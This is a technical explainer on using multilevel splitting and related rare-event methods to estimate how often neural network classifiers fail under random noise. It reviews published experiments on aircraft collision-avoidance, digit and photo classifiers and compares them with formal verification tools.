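Computer rounding also affects the choice of score. Suppose a network has only two possible answers and its margin is m = 4(X − 4.75), where X is the standard normal variable of the earlier example, so it fails when X reaches 4.75. Softmax, the usual last step of a classifier, turns the network's outputs into probabilities that sum to 1, and here it gives the right answer probability 1/(1 + eᵐ). One minus this probability is a strictly increasing function of m and equals 0.5 at the failure threshold, so in exact arithmetic it gives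 the same run as the margin.

In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is common for language models, there is no number between 0.9961 and 1. Any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, which here happens whenever X is below 3.19. In the standard 32-bit format it happens only when X is below about 0.42. The table assumes 1,000 particles, p₀ = 0.1, independent draws, and a program that steps over plateaus:

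| Score | Inputs sharing the lowest score | Levels | Relative error | Runs that return zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | none | 6 | 23% | almost none |
| 1 − probability, 32-bit | 66% | 6 | 23% | almost none |
| 1 − probability, 16-bit | 99.93% | 4 | 120% | 49% |
| Failed or not | 99.9999% | 1 | 3,100% | 99.9% |

All four scores define the same failure event, apart from rounding at the 16-bit threshold, which changes p by about 1%. The 32-bit plateau is harmless because it lies below the first level. The 16-bit plateau covers the first three levels, so on average fewer than one particle in the first thousand gets above it. Real moves would make this worse, because if a single particle did get above it, the whole next population would descend from that particle.

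It helps to compute the margin from the raw outputs, as Webb and colleagues did, or to compute the wrong answer's probability directly, because floating-point numbers are spaced much more finely near 0 than near 1. Taking a logarithm after rounding does not help, because values rounded to the same number have the same logarithm.

Raw outputs can be coarse too. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports that in bfloat16 the log-probabilities of near-certain answers changed in steps of 0.0625 to 0.5. A prompt's score could also change with the amount of padding, the filler that makes all prompts in a batch equally long. An unmoved particle could then pass a level in one batch and fail it in the next, so it is worth checking that the same input always gets the same score.

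### The ideal score

The best possible score for the restart version is the chance that the run will eventually fail given its current state. Researchers in molecular dynamics call this function the committor. In the driving example, the committor for a car 10 metres behind another might be 0.2 when the car ahead is braking and 0.001 when it is pulling away.

The variance formula of Cérou and colleagues shows why the committor is best. Measure each level by its depth d, the logarithm of one over the chance of reaching it, so that failure lies at depth ln(1/p). Among the states in which runs first reach depth d, the chances of eventual failure have some mean and some standard deviation. Let c(d) be the standard deviation divided by the mean. For large N, the formula then becomes

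N × relative variance = ∫ (1 + 2c(d)²) dd, from d = 0 to d = ln(1/p)

The 1 gives the ideal variance, which no score can reduce. The other term is zero for the committor, because all states at one of its levels have the same chance of failing by definition. If c is 1 at every depth, the run needs three times as many particles as with the committor for the same error. The worst score has levels that mix states that are certain to fail with states that cannot, and its variance is about twice that of plain Monte Carlo with N runs. At p = 10⁻⁶, a 10% error would take about 200 million particles with the worst score and 1,400 with the committor.

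The committor's value at the start of the run is p itself, so a tester who knew the function would already know p. Computing the function is also harder than estimating p. For a process that moves continuously, Cérou and colleagues note that it typically requires solving a partial differential equation. For a language model, Yang and colleagues write the committor of a partial text as the average of the committors of all its one-token extensions, weighted by the probability of each next token. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. According to *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018), the committor would also give the best proposal for importance sampling, so that proposal is just as hard to compute.

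A practical score only has to rank states in roughly the same order as the committor does. The committor doesn't help with inputs that are complete from the start, such as a noisy image of a 7. The network either fails on that image or doesn't, so the probability of failure is already 0 or 1, and the "ideal" score is the useless one in the last row of the table.

### Right on average, wrong in most runs

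The restart version is unbiased for any score, but experiments by Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues show that this can offer little reassurance. In one experiment, a point drifts at random over a landscape with a left well and a right well, connected by two routes. The point starts near the left well, and the rare event is that it reaches the right well before it falls back into the left one.

They compared several scores, including the point's distance from the left well and its horizontal position. Each run had 100 particles, and they made 6 million runs with each score:

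| | Distance from left well | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an estimate above zero | 62% | 92% |
| Of these, all arrivals by the upper route | 51% | 0.04% |
| Average estimate in those runs | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Of these, all arrivals by the lower route | 48% | 99% |
| Average estimate in those runs | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average over all runs | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

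The overall averages agree, as the theorem requires. But about three quarters of the true probability comes from the upper route, and a tester who made a hundred runs with the horizontal score would probably see hardly any of it and report about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, roughly a quarter of the true value. The upper route passes through a basin that scores 1.83 on distance, just below the top level of 1.9. The same basin scores 0 on horizontal position, halfway between the start at −0.9 and the top level at 0.9. The horizontal score doesn't reward the climb to the basin, so the run copies points on the lower route instead.

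After 6 million runs, the confidence interval for the upper route's contribution was still 39 times wider with the horizontal score than with the distance score. Matching the distance score's precision would take about 1,500 times as many runs. On a second landscape, the researchers varied the number of routes. With one route, all four scores they tried did about equally well. With two, estimates made with the horizontal score again fluctuated far more than the others.

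Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, found a similar pattern in systems with two degrees of freedom. With scores other than the committor, the variance peaked at phase transitions, and the estimates could converge much more slowly than the usual theory predicts. Using the committor as the score removed both problems.

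### Choosing a score for a network

For a classifier, the margin is the natural choice. Its top level coincides with failure, it does not saturate if computed from the raw outputs, and each evaluation takes one run of the network. Splitting can still miss a whole failure region if the margin there stays low until just before failure.

The probability of the right class is a worse choice when there are more than two classes, because no threshold on it coincides with failure. If the network gives 7 a probability of 0.3 and every other digit about 0.08, the answer is right, but if it gives 7 a probability of 0.45 and 1 a probability of 0.55, the answer is wrong. With ten digits, failure is impossible when 7 has a probability above 0.5 and certain when it has one below 0.1. In between, failure depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other digits.

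Cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimises, is minus the logarithm of this same probability, so it ranks images identically and has the same mismatch. A tester can still use it by setting the top level at a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69), which every failure reaches, and then checking which of the final images the network misreads. For gradient moves, the loss has the advantage of changing smoothly at points where one rival digit overtakes another and the margin has a kink.

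When failure means crossing a physical limit, the distance to that limit is a natural score, and its top level matches failure by construction. Au and Beck used roof movement this way for a building. Webb and colleagues used a similar score for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, expressing each safety property as a function that reaches zero when the network violates it. In the restart version, such a distance can differ greatly from the committor, as it does in the two-car example.

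A learned failure predictor is meant to approximate the committor. Yang and colleagues object that the training data would contain only about one failure per 1/p ordinary runs, so training the predictor is itself a rare-event problem. Menesch, Taimre and Vaisman, in *Automated adaptive multilevel splitting*, avoid this by starting with a noisier version of the system, in which the event is common. They run splitting with a simple score, fit a new score to the states that the run visited, reduce the noise, and repeat until they reach the original system.

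The tests compared the learned score with the plain distance to the centre of the target region, on three systems with 2, 5 and 10 dimensions and probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹. After allowing for computing time, the learned score generally did better on the rarer events. The method struggled on the most rugged landscape, and the fitting became a handicap in higher dimensions, even though the largest system had far fewer dimensions than a network with 784 inputs.

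The score can also be learned from recorded data. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) estimates the committor this way and uses it as the splitting score, so the user doesn't have to design one, and the estimates can become more precise. In either case, an imperfect predictor should only set the levels, and the real failure test should determine the last factor in the probability estimate.

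A yes/no judge provides no intermediate levels, so splitting with it reduces to plain Monte Carlo. A judge that rates outputs from 1 to 10 does provide them, and splitting works if each level is reasonably common among the outputs that reached the one before. A judge model's probability of answering "yes" gives a finer score, but it can saturate like any other softmax probability. Even a continuous score may be a poor guide when outputs are unfinished. On half-written stories, the estimator of Liu and colleagues was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling when it used the judge's score alone.

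## What happened when splitting was tried on classifiers?

Webb and colleagues began with the six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. It has a layer of 40 linear units, a pooling layer, 19 hidden units and two outputs. The test set has 500 properties, each with its own limits on the inputs. The network is so small that formal verification had already settled all 500, showing that it can violate 172 of them and can never violate the other 328.

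Webb and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from within each property's limits and ran splitting with 10,000 particles, p₀ = 0.1 and 1,000 moves per particle at each level. For comparison, they made 10 billion plain Monte Carlo draws per property. Both methods returned zero for all 328 safe properties. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the other 172, while plain Monte Carlo found none for 8 of them.

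The 328 zeros were guaranteed, because no sampling method can find a counterexample that doesn't exist. The 8 extra counterexamples are better evidence for splitting. By the rule of 3, a property with no failures in 10¹⁰ draws probably has a failure probability below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The 8 counterexamples also remain valid even if the estimated probabilities are wrong.

### Three seconds against three minutes

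A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, and plain Monte Carlo took about 3 minutes. For a property with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the splitting run makes about 60 million network calls, while plain Monte Carlo makes 10 billion. The splitting count includes the final round of moves, after which every particle is a failure.

This comparison overstates splitting's advantage, because estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes far fewer than 10 billion draws. With 10,000 particles, splitting's ideal relative error at 10⁻⁶ is about 7%. Plain Monte Carlo reaches the same error with about 190 million draws, which would also take about 3 seconds at the reported speed. For this tiny network, splitting therefore saves time only on rarer failures. At 10⁻⁹, plain Monte Carlo would need over half an hour to match splitting's error.

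To check accuracy, Webb and colleagues used only properties with failure probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷. At that probability, 10 billion draws contain about 3,000 failures, so the reference estimate is accurate to about 2%. They tried p₀ at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, with 100, 250 or 1,000 moves. The bias from a large p₀ grew as failures became rarer, probably because small errors from imperfect moves accumulate over more levels. Reaching 10⁻⁶ takes 20 levels with p₀ = 0.5 and six with p₀ = 0.1. These errors were still small compared with the differences between properties, so almost any of the settings would have been good enough for ranking the properties by risk.

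### Noise on digits and photographs

Webb and colleagues next trained image classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They shifted every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and estimated how often the network's answer changed. They used 10,000 particles and tested ten images at several values of ε. The results were similar across images, and the team published the curve for one.

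As ε shrank, the estimated failure probability fell along a smooth curve. Where failures were common enough to check with plain Monte Carlo, splitting's estimates closely matched those from 5 billion Monte Carlo draws. Plain Monte Carlo took about twenty minutes per estimate, compared with a few minutes for splitting. For digits, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, about four times as many as the digits, and needed more moves for the same accuracy, as expected from random-walk theory.

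Where failures were too rare for plain Monte Carlo, Webb and colleagues used their longest splitting runs as the reference, with 1,000 moves per level for digits and 2,000 for photographs. The estimates converged as the number of moves rose. This shows that the shorter runs needed more moves, but it can't reveal an error that all the runs share, such as a failure region that none of them reached.

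Part of the difficulty may come from how the algorithm tuned its moves. Each particle had its own step size. After every round, the algorithm halved the step if fewer than 23.4% of the particle's moves had succeeded and otherwise multiplied it by 1.02. A particle whose step was halved once would need about 35 rounds without another halving to recover, more than most runs have. Small steps suit deep levels, but one unlucky early round could slow a particle for the rest of the run.

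### A network with two million parameters

The largest test used a DenseNet, a deep image network with about 2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. Webb and colleagues used 300 particles and up to 2,000 moves per level. They report that each splitting estimate took five to fifteen minutes, while 5 million plain Monte Carlo draws took about an hour, and that the two methods' estimates agreed.

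Splitting's advantage here is smaller than those times suggest. At 2,000 moves, a round takes 600,000 calls, so estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six rounds, or 3.6 million calls. The ideal relative error with 300 particles is 42%, which plain Monte Carlo can match with 5.6 million draws. Splitting's advantage grows quickly below 10⁻⁶, but 5 million plain Monte Carlo draws are too few to check the estimate there.

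The plots also make a single run look more reliable than it is, because their error bars show three standard errors of the mean over 30 runs. If each run is typically off by 42%, the mean has a standard error of about 8%, and three of those are hardly visible on an axis that covers many powers of ten. A tester who makes only one run should expect an error of around 42%.

### From an estimate to a pass or fail

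A regulator or developer may only need assurance that the failure probability is below some limit. Tit and colleagues (2021) therefore turned the problem into a hypothesis test. The user chooses a critical probability p_c and an error rate α. The null hypothesis is that the failure probability is above p_c, and the test certifies the network only if the evidence against this is strong enough.

The evidence is the number of replacements in a run of the last-particle algorithm. If the moves are perfect, this number follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), so a safer network needs more replacements before all its particles fail. The test works as follows:

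1. Find the smallest number m such that a network with failure probability exactly p_c would need m or more replacements with probability at most α.
2. Run the last-particle algorithm.
3. If all the particles fail before m replacements, stop and refuse the certificate. The run also gives an estimate of p.
4. If m replacements pass and some particle still has not failed, certify the network.

A network with a failure probability above p_c needs fewer replacements on average, so its chance of wrongly passing is below α. For p_c = 10⁻¹⁰, α = 1% and two particles, m is 64. If each replacement takes 40 moves, the test needs at most about 2,560 network calls. Plain Monte Carlo would need 46 billion draws without a failure to support the same claim.

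The test pays for this economy by refusing many safe networks. With two particles, a network with a failure probability of 10⁻¹², a hundred times better than required, passes only about 13% of the time. More particles make the test more discriminating. The table assumes perfect moves, p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 1%:

| Particles | Replacements needed to pass | Most network calls, at 40 per replacement | Failure probability that passes half the time | Failure probability that passes 90% of the time |
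|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 2,560 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 10 | 267 | 10,680 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 20 | 512 | 20,480 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

Tit and colleagues accept these refusals because refusing to certify a safe network is a less serious mistake than certifying an unsafe one. They used two particles for all their tests on real networks.

### Does the guarantee hold with real moves?

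Tit and colleagues checked the error rate on a problem with a known answer. The inputs were independent normal variables, and failure meant that the first one exceeded a threshold. They set the true failure probability exactly at the critical level, allowed a 5% error rate, and made 1,000 runs with each of fifteen combinations of particle count and moves per replacement. The share of wrong certificates ranged from 2.6% to 5.2%, which is consistent with the guarantee. Two particles with 25 moves per replacement used the fewest calls, about 1,050, and gave 3.8%.

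This is an easy problem, though, because the score depends on a single direction, and the kernel (the conditional sampler in another notation) handles such scores well in any number of dimensions. For general scores, Tit and colleagues prove that the error rate approaches the guaranteed one as the number of moves grows. But the convergence speed they prove is too pessimistic to use for deciding whether 20 or 40 moves are enough for a particular network.

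Too few moves can make an unsafe network pass. Suppose there are two particles and the copy of the survivor never moves, so both have the same score. The next replacement deletes one and copies the other. The level does not rise, but the replacement still counts towards m, so a run that is completely stuck will reach m and certify the network.

This could happen with the published settings for the large image networks. The step strength starts at 1 and shrinks by only 0.1% after a replacement in which too few moves succeed, so it is still about 0.95 by the time a run with two particles has reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If the score behaved like a weighted sum of the inputs, fewer than 1% of moves at that depth would succeed, and after 20 moves the copy would still be in its original place about five times in six. The released code may adapt the step strength faster, and the test on the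 known problem showed no sign of trouble, but Tit and colleagues don't report how often the particles moved on the real networks.

### Aircraft, digits and ImageNet

The first real networks tested were the 45 in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Tit and colleagues tested five properties of each, 225 cases in all, with a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The test certified 118 cases and needed at most about 11,000 calls to the network per case, but a formal verifier found nine of the certified cases unsafe. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions, so repetition didn't expose the mistakes.

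The digit experiments used four networks, 100 images and a critical probability of 10⁻³⁵. The share of images certified fell from 99% at ε = 0.015 to 85% at ε = 0.1. Each test took about a second and, with 40 moves per replacement, at most seven or eight thousand calls. Again, ten runs on the same image always agreed.

The largest networks were MobileNet and ResNet50, which classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. Tit and colleagues took 100 images that each network classified correctly, and used a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and 20 moves per replacement:

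| Network | ε | Images certified | Average network calls | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 71% | 1,388 | 21 s |
| MobileNet | 0.03 | 64% | 1,274 | 19 s |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 50% | 1,037 | 15 s |
| ResNet50 | 0.02 | 81% | 1,537 | 34 s |
| ResNet50 | 0.03 | 71% | 1,434 | 31 s |
| ResNet50 | 0.06 | 59% | 1,160 | 26 s |

The number of calls falls as the noise grows because a run stops early when it finds failures, while a run that ends in a certificate always makes the maximum number of calls.

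ResNet50 has roughly ten times as many parameters as the DenseNet and takes photographs with about fifty times as many inputs, yet its test took seconds instead of minutes. Tit and colleagues report that their method needs four orders of magnitude fewer calls than the earlier one. That figure compares about 50 calls for one replacement with a million for one level. But a replacement with two particles lowers the probability by a factor of only about 1.6, while a level lowers it by a factor of ten, so a fairer figure is about 4,000 times fewer calls.

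The two methods also differ in what they produce. With two particles, an estimate of a probability near 10⁻¹⁵ is typically off by almost two orders of magnitude in either direction. That error is acceptable in a test that allows for it, but too large for estimating the probability itself.

Tit and colleagues did not use plain Monte Carlo to check the results on any of these networks. The critical probabilities they chose were too small for such a check, but they could have run the same code with a critical probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, where a few million draws would have shown whether the certificates were right.

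### Work since 2023

Later work improved the methods but mostly went back to small images. A 2023 estimator by Tit and colleagues added gradients. Tit and Furon (2024) replaced splitting with importance sampling in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*. They tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and acknowledged that it could not handle inputs as large as ImageNet's. Zhao (2025) surveyed the field in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* and found no benchmark for comparing such estimators. Of the 15 entries in his table of work since 2019, 12 deal only with image classification, and four use splitting.

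In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked what share of all plausible images have a failure probability below some limit, whereas the image experiments described so far estimate failures around one image at a time. They sampled characters from a program that generates human-like handwritten characters in 50 classes, and estimated the failure probability around each one under small pixel noise.

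Splitting took about 100 seconds per character, so Li and colleagues ran it on only a few dozen and predicted the failure probabilities of the rest. For every character they measured the margin on 200 noisy copies, computed its mean and standard deviation, and predicted the failure probability as if the margin were normally distributed. With a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, for example, failure would be five standard deviations from the mean and have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. On the characters where they had run splitting, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of this prediction to the logarithm of the splitting estimate. They then used the line to correct the predictions for the remaining characters.

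The table gives the percentage of characters with a failure probability below each limit. The figures after ± are standard deviations over 30 repetitions:

| Method | Characters | Time | Below 10⁻⁵ | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | Below 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 25 | 7,357 s | 96.7 ± 4.5 | – | – |
| Splitting | 70 | 7,262 s | 94.9 ± 2.7 | 87.6 ± 3.5 | 76.4 ± 4.7 |
| Splitting on 60, predictions for the rest | 800 | 6,878 s | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 86.4 ± 0.9 | 73.5 ± 2.8 |

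Li and colleagues treat all three methods as unbiased and rank them by their standard deviations. But choosing 70 characters at random would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 2.6 points in the first column of percentages, 3.9 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The spread in the splitting row therefore comes almost entirely from which characters the program happened to generate, and is almost no guide to the accuracy of splitting. They also used only 10 moves per level, on images of the same size for which Webb and colleagues needed at least 250. Combining splitting with predictions clearly gets more out of a fixed budget, but any error in the splitting estimates carries over to the predictions.

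The plain Monte Carlo row is a weak check even at 10⁻⁵, because it uses 100,000 draws per character. A character with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁵ would produce no failures in 37% of such tests.

### A case where subset simulation was wrong

Standard subset simulation did worst in the most recent test, by Wang and colleagues in 2026. They measured the failure probability for each of 100 images of digits with a million plain Monte Carlo draws, and the average was 4.0 × 10⁻³. Standard subset simulation gave 9.6 × 10⁻³, more than twice as high, with about 450,000 classifier calls per image.

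Their alternative replaces the hand-made score with a learned one. They train an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers, so that failing and normal images land in different regions. The score is a simple geometric measure of how close an image is to the failing region, such as its position along the line from the centre of the normal images to the centre of the failing ones. They screened 13 such measures on 50 other images and kept the best five. All five gave averages between 4.02 × 10⁻³ and 4.03 × 10⁻³, with 660,000 to 715,000 calls per image.

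Wang and colleagues blame the baseline's error on a badly placed threshold that counted images as failures too readily. They took the baseline's settings from an earlier tool for a related task, finding noise that makes an explanation of a classifier's answer go wrong. If they are right about the cause, the result shows a risk of using scores whose top level does not coincide with failure, but is little evidence against using the margin, which has no threshold to tune.

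The learned scores' excellent agreement with the reference also needs careful interpretation. Their mean error per image was only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the images had similar failure probabilities, the reference, which used a million plain draws, would be off by about 5 × 10⁻⁵, more than the learned scores differed from it. So either a few images account for most of the failures, or the two sets of estimates share some samples. Sharing is possible because the Monte Carlo draws also supplied the experiment's dataset. Splitting is unnecessary for a failure probability of 0.4%, because 25,000 plain draws measure it to within 10%.

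Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the moves are good enough, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability with 95% confidence, even if the tester stops a run early. The theorem limits overestimates of the risk but not underestimates, which are the main worry for someone deciding whether a classifier is safe to use.

### How far down the checks reach

A plain Monte Carlo reference is good to about 10% only if it contains a hundred failures, which sets a floor for each experiment. The table compares that floor with the smallest probabilities for which people used splitting:

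| Experiment | Inputs | Reference draws | Reference good to 10% down to | Splitting used down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, collision detection | 6 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Webb and colleagues, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 784 and 3,072 | 5 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | below the reach of the reference |
| Webb and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 5 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | below the reach of the reference |
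| Tit and colleagues, ImageNet | about 150,000 | none | – | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Li and colleagues, characters | 784 | 10⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Wang and colleagues, MNIST | 784 | 10⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻³ on average |

The best-checked results are still those of Webb and colleagues from 2018, on networks that were small even by the standards of the time. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers applied splitting to larger networks and estimated much smaller probabilities, but none of these experiments extended the range in which an independent reference confirmed the estimates.

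The smooth curves are some evidence that splitting stays accurate below the floor. If splitting agrees with plain Monte Carlo at large ε, and its estimates then fall steadily as ε shrinks, a sudden breakdown is unlikely. But this check could miss an error caused by a narrow failure region close to the clean image. At large ε the region would hold a negligible share of the failures, so missing it would not spoil the agreement. At small ε it might be the only failure region within ε of the image, and a run that missed it would greatly underestimate the failure probability while the curve stayed smooth.

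## How does a splitting estimate compare with formal verification?

A splitting run can overlook a narrow failure region close to the clean image. A formal verifier that finishes its work cannot.

### How a verifier reaches a proof

Verifiers push bounds through the network layer by layer. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a tiny network whose inputs are x₁, between −2 and 2, and x₂, between −1 and 3:

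a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂)

output = max(0, 2a + b) − 2 × max(0, 4a − 2b)

A unit of the form max(0, ·) is a ReLU, the type most verification research deals with. Suppose that failure means an output of 25 or more. Over the whole box, a is at most 7 and b is at most 18, so the output is at most 2 × 7 + 18 = 32, which doesn't rule out a failure. This bound is loose because a and b can't both be at their largest for the same input. The true maximum output is only about 18.9.

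The verifier therefore cuts the box into pieces. Where x₁ is at most 0, a is at most 3 and b at most 18, so the output is at most 24. The same arithmetic gives at most 22 for x₁ between 0 and 1, and at most 23 for x₁ between 1 and 2. The three pieces cover the box, so the output cannot reach 25 and the property is proved. This procedure is called branch and bound. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, note that the leading tools in recent verification competitions rely on it.

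The number of pieces can grow very quickly. Tit and colleagues point out that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Splitting needs only forward passes, and Webb and colleagues stress that the computation it requires grows in proportion to that of one pass, whatever the architecture.

Verifiers can nevertheless handle much more than tiny examples. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, using hardware of equal cost. The problems include controllers with a handful of inputs and image networks with thousands, but each covers only a limited region of inputs. Exact methods for verifying robustness over the whole input space at once are limited to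 networks with a few hundred parameters, according to *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025).

### What a zero leaves open

Formal verification and splitting can both refute a property by finding an input that violates it, so they differ when no failure is found. A verifier's proof then rules out failures, while a splitting estimate of zero means only that failures are probably rarer than the smallest probability the run could detect.

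Verification researchers call a method sound if it never certifies a network that can fail, and complete if it certifies every network that can't. The hypothesis test of Tit and colleagues is complete but not sound. Completeness alone guarantees little, since a program that certified every network would also be complete. Tit and colleagues therefore bound the chance of a wrong certificate by α + (1 − α)q, where α is the test's error rate and q is the chance that a network's failure probability lies above zero but below the critical value. With α = 1% and q = 4%, the bound is about 5%. Reducing α can't bring the bound below q, so getting it under 4% requires a lower critical value.

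Failures can be extremely improbable and still easy for an attacker to find. Suppose that the digit network's margin is a weighted sum of the 784 pixel shifts, with weights of equal size, and that each shift is uniform between −ε and ε. The sum is largest when every pixel shifts by the full ε in the direction that raises the margin. If the network fails once the sum reaches half of that maximum, an attacker needs to shift each pixel by only ε/2 in that direction. Random shifts mostly cancel, so a typical random image reaches about 2% of the maximum, and the chance of reaching 50% is below 10⁻¹³⁹.

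No realistic amount of camera noise would cause this failure, so splitting's estimate of zero is reasonable for noise, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that an attacker couldn't cause it. Lowering the floor to 10⁻¹⁵⁰ could let splitting detect this failure, but no floor is low enough if the failure requires one pixel to have an exact value, because that has probability zero under continuous noise.

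### Certificates for 50 digits

Webb and colleagues compared splitting with certificates on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. They trained it normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then for another 100 with a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. That method builds a convex set containing every output that a permitted change to the image could produce, and trains the network to classify even the worst point in the set correctly. If every point in the set gives the correct class, the image gets a certificate. Otherwise it remains undecided, because the worst point may be one that no real input produces.

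The share of the 50 test images with a certificate is a lower bound on the share that are truly robust. The share for which splitting returned zero, with the floor at about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, is an upper bound. Both bounds are certain, and the upper one holds even if the particles explore poorly, because an image is excluded only when the run finds an actual failure.

The certificates were often unavailable because the GPU ran out of memory, at every epoch for ε = 0.2 and 0.3 and before epoch 32 for ε = 0.1. Their memory use depends on how many ReLU units can switch on or off within the region. Splitting worked throughout and showed effects that the certificates could not. Certified training helped at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the network was already mostly robust to random noise before that training began, and at ε = 0.3 its robustness started to fall after about 20 epochs.

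Webb and colleagues argue that their upper bound is also meaningful in itself, as the share of images on which failures are rarer than a chosen limit. Their argument is fair for random noise. As a bound on robustness to attack, it is probably loose, for the reason the 784-pixel sum illustrates. A gradient attack, which searches directly for the most harmful direction, also gives a guaranteed upper bound, and usually a lower one.

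### 225 aircraft cases

Tit and colleagues ran their test against ERAN, a verification toolkit, on the 225 ACAS Xu cases. ERAN used an exact solver with a limit of 600 seconds:

| | ERAN proved safe | ERAN found unsafe | ERAN undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting certified | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Splitting found a failure | 0 | 103 | 4 |

Splitting was faster on four of the five properties. It also settled four of the six cases that ERAN could not, because it found real counterexamples in them. For the other two, it gave only statistical certificates.

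Tit and colleagues attribute the nine wrong certificates to setting the critical probability too high, at 10⁻⁵⁰. That is hard to believe for a network with five inputs. A region with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ under uniform noise would be, on average, about 10⁻¹⁰ times as wide as the box along each input. That is much finer than the 32-bit arithmetic in which networks normally run, which resolves only about one part in ten million. It seems more likely that particles got stuck below the failure threshold, because their replacements still count towards a certificate.

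On digits, Tit and colleagues used ERAN's faster method, DeepPoly, which bounds the network once and is inconclusive if the bounds are too loose. At ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 82% of the images robust, and splitting found no failure for 99%. At ε = 0.1, the figures were 22% and 85%, so the truly robust share could be anywhere in that range, and neither method can narrow it alone. DeepPoly took 6 to 9 seconds per image, several times as long as splitting.

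### Guaranteed limits on the probability

Some verifiers compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on the failure probability. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues divides the input space into boxes and sorts them into safe, unsafe and undecided. The lower limit is the total probability of the unsafe boxes, and the upper limit is one minus the total probability of the safe boxes.

In the two-input example with uniform inputs, the first cut at x₁ = 0 proves the left half safe and leaves the right half undecided, so the failure probability is between 0 and 0.5. The cut at x₁ = 1 proves the rest safe, so the probability is exactly zero, which no amount of sampling could establish. The algorithm cuts the undecided boxes with the largest probability first, in large batches on a graphics processor. On a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems, it took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool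 took 33 minutes.

Formal verification is difficult with many inputs, because cutting the range of each of 784 pixels just once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, reduce the number of boxes by sampling points near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs and fitting a regression tree to them, so that the cuts follow the boundary. The gap between the lower and upper limits on the probability was 0.015 to 0.076 on nine ACAS Xu networks, each with six layers of 50 units, and 0.08 to 0.65 on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs.

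The failure probability of the best aircraft network therefore lies between zero and 1.5%. The program stops when no undecided box has a probability above 10⁻⁵, so at least 1,500 undecided boxes remained. Determining a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ would require a gap between the bounds about 15,000 times smaller. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

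Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, avoid cutting the input space. They pick a ReLU unit and consider separately the inputs that switch it on and those that switch it off. In each branch the unit is a linear function. Once every unit is fixed, the whole network is linear, and the probability of a branch is the probability that random inputs satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Their program had 120 seconds to decide whether a network stays correct with probability at least 95%. The table gives the share of problems decided, using the better of their two rules for picking units:

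| Network | Cutting inputs (Boetius and colleagues) | Fixing units (Wang and Tsiotras) |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 92% | 48% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 units | 33% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, medium-sized competition networks | 7% | 57% |

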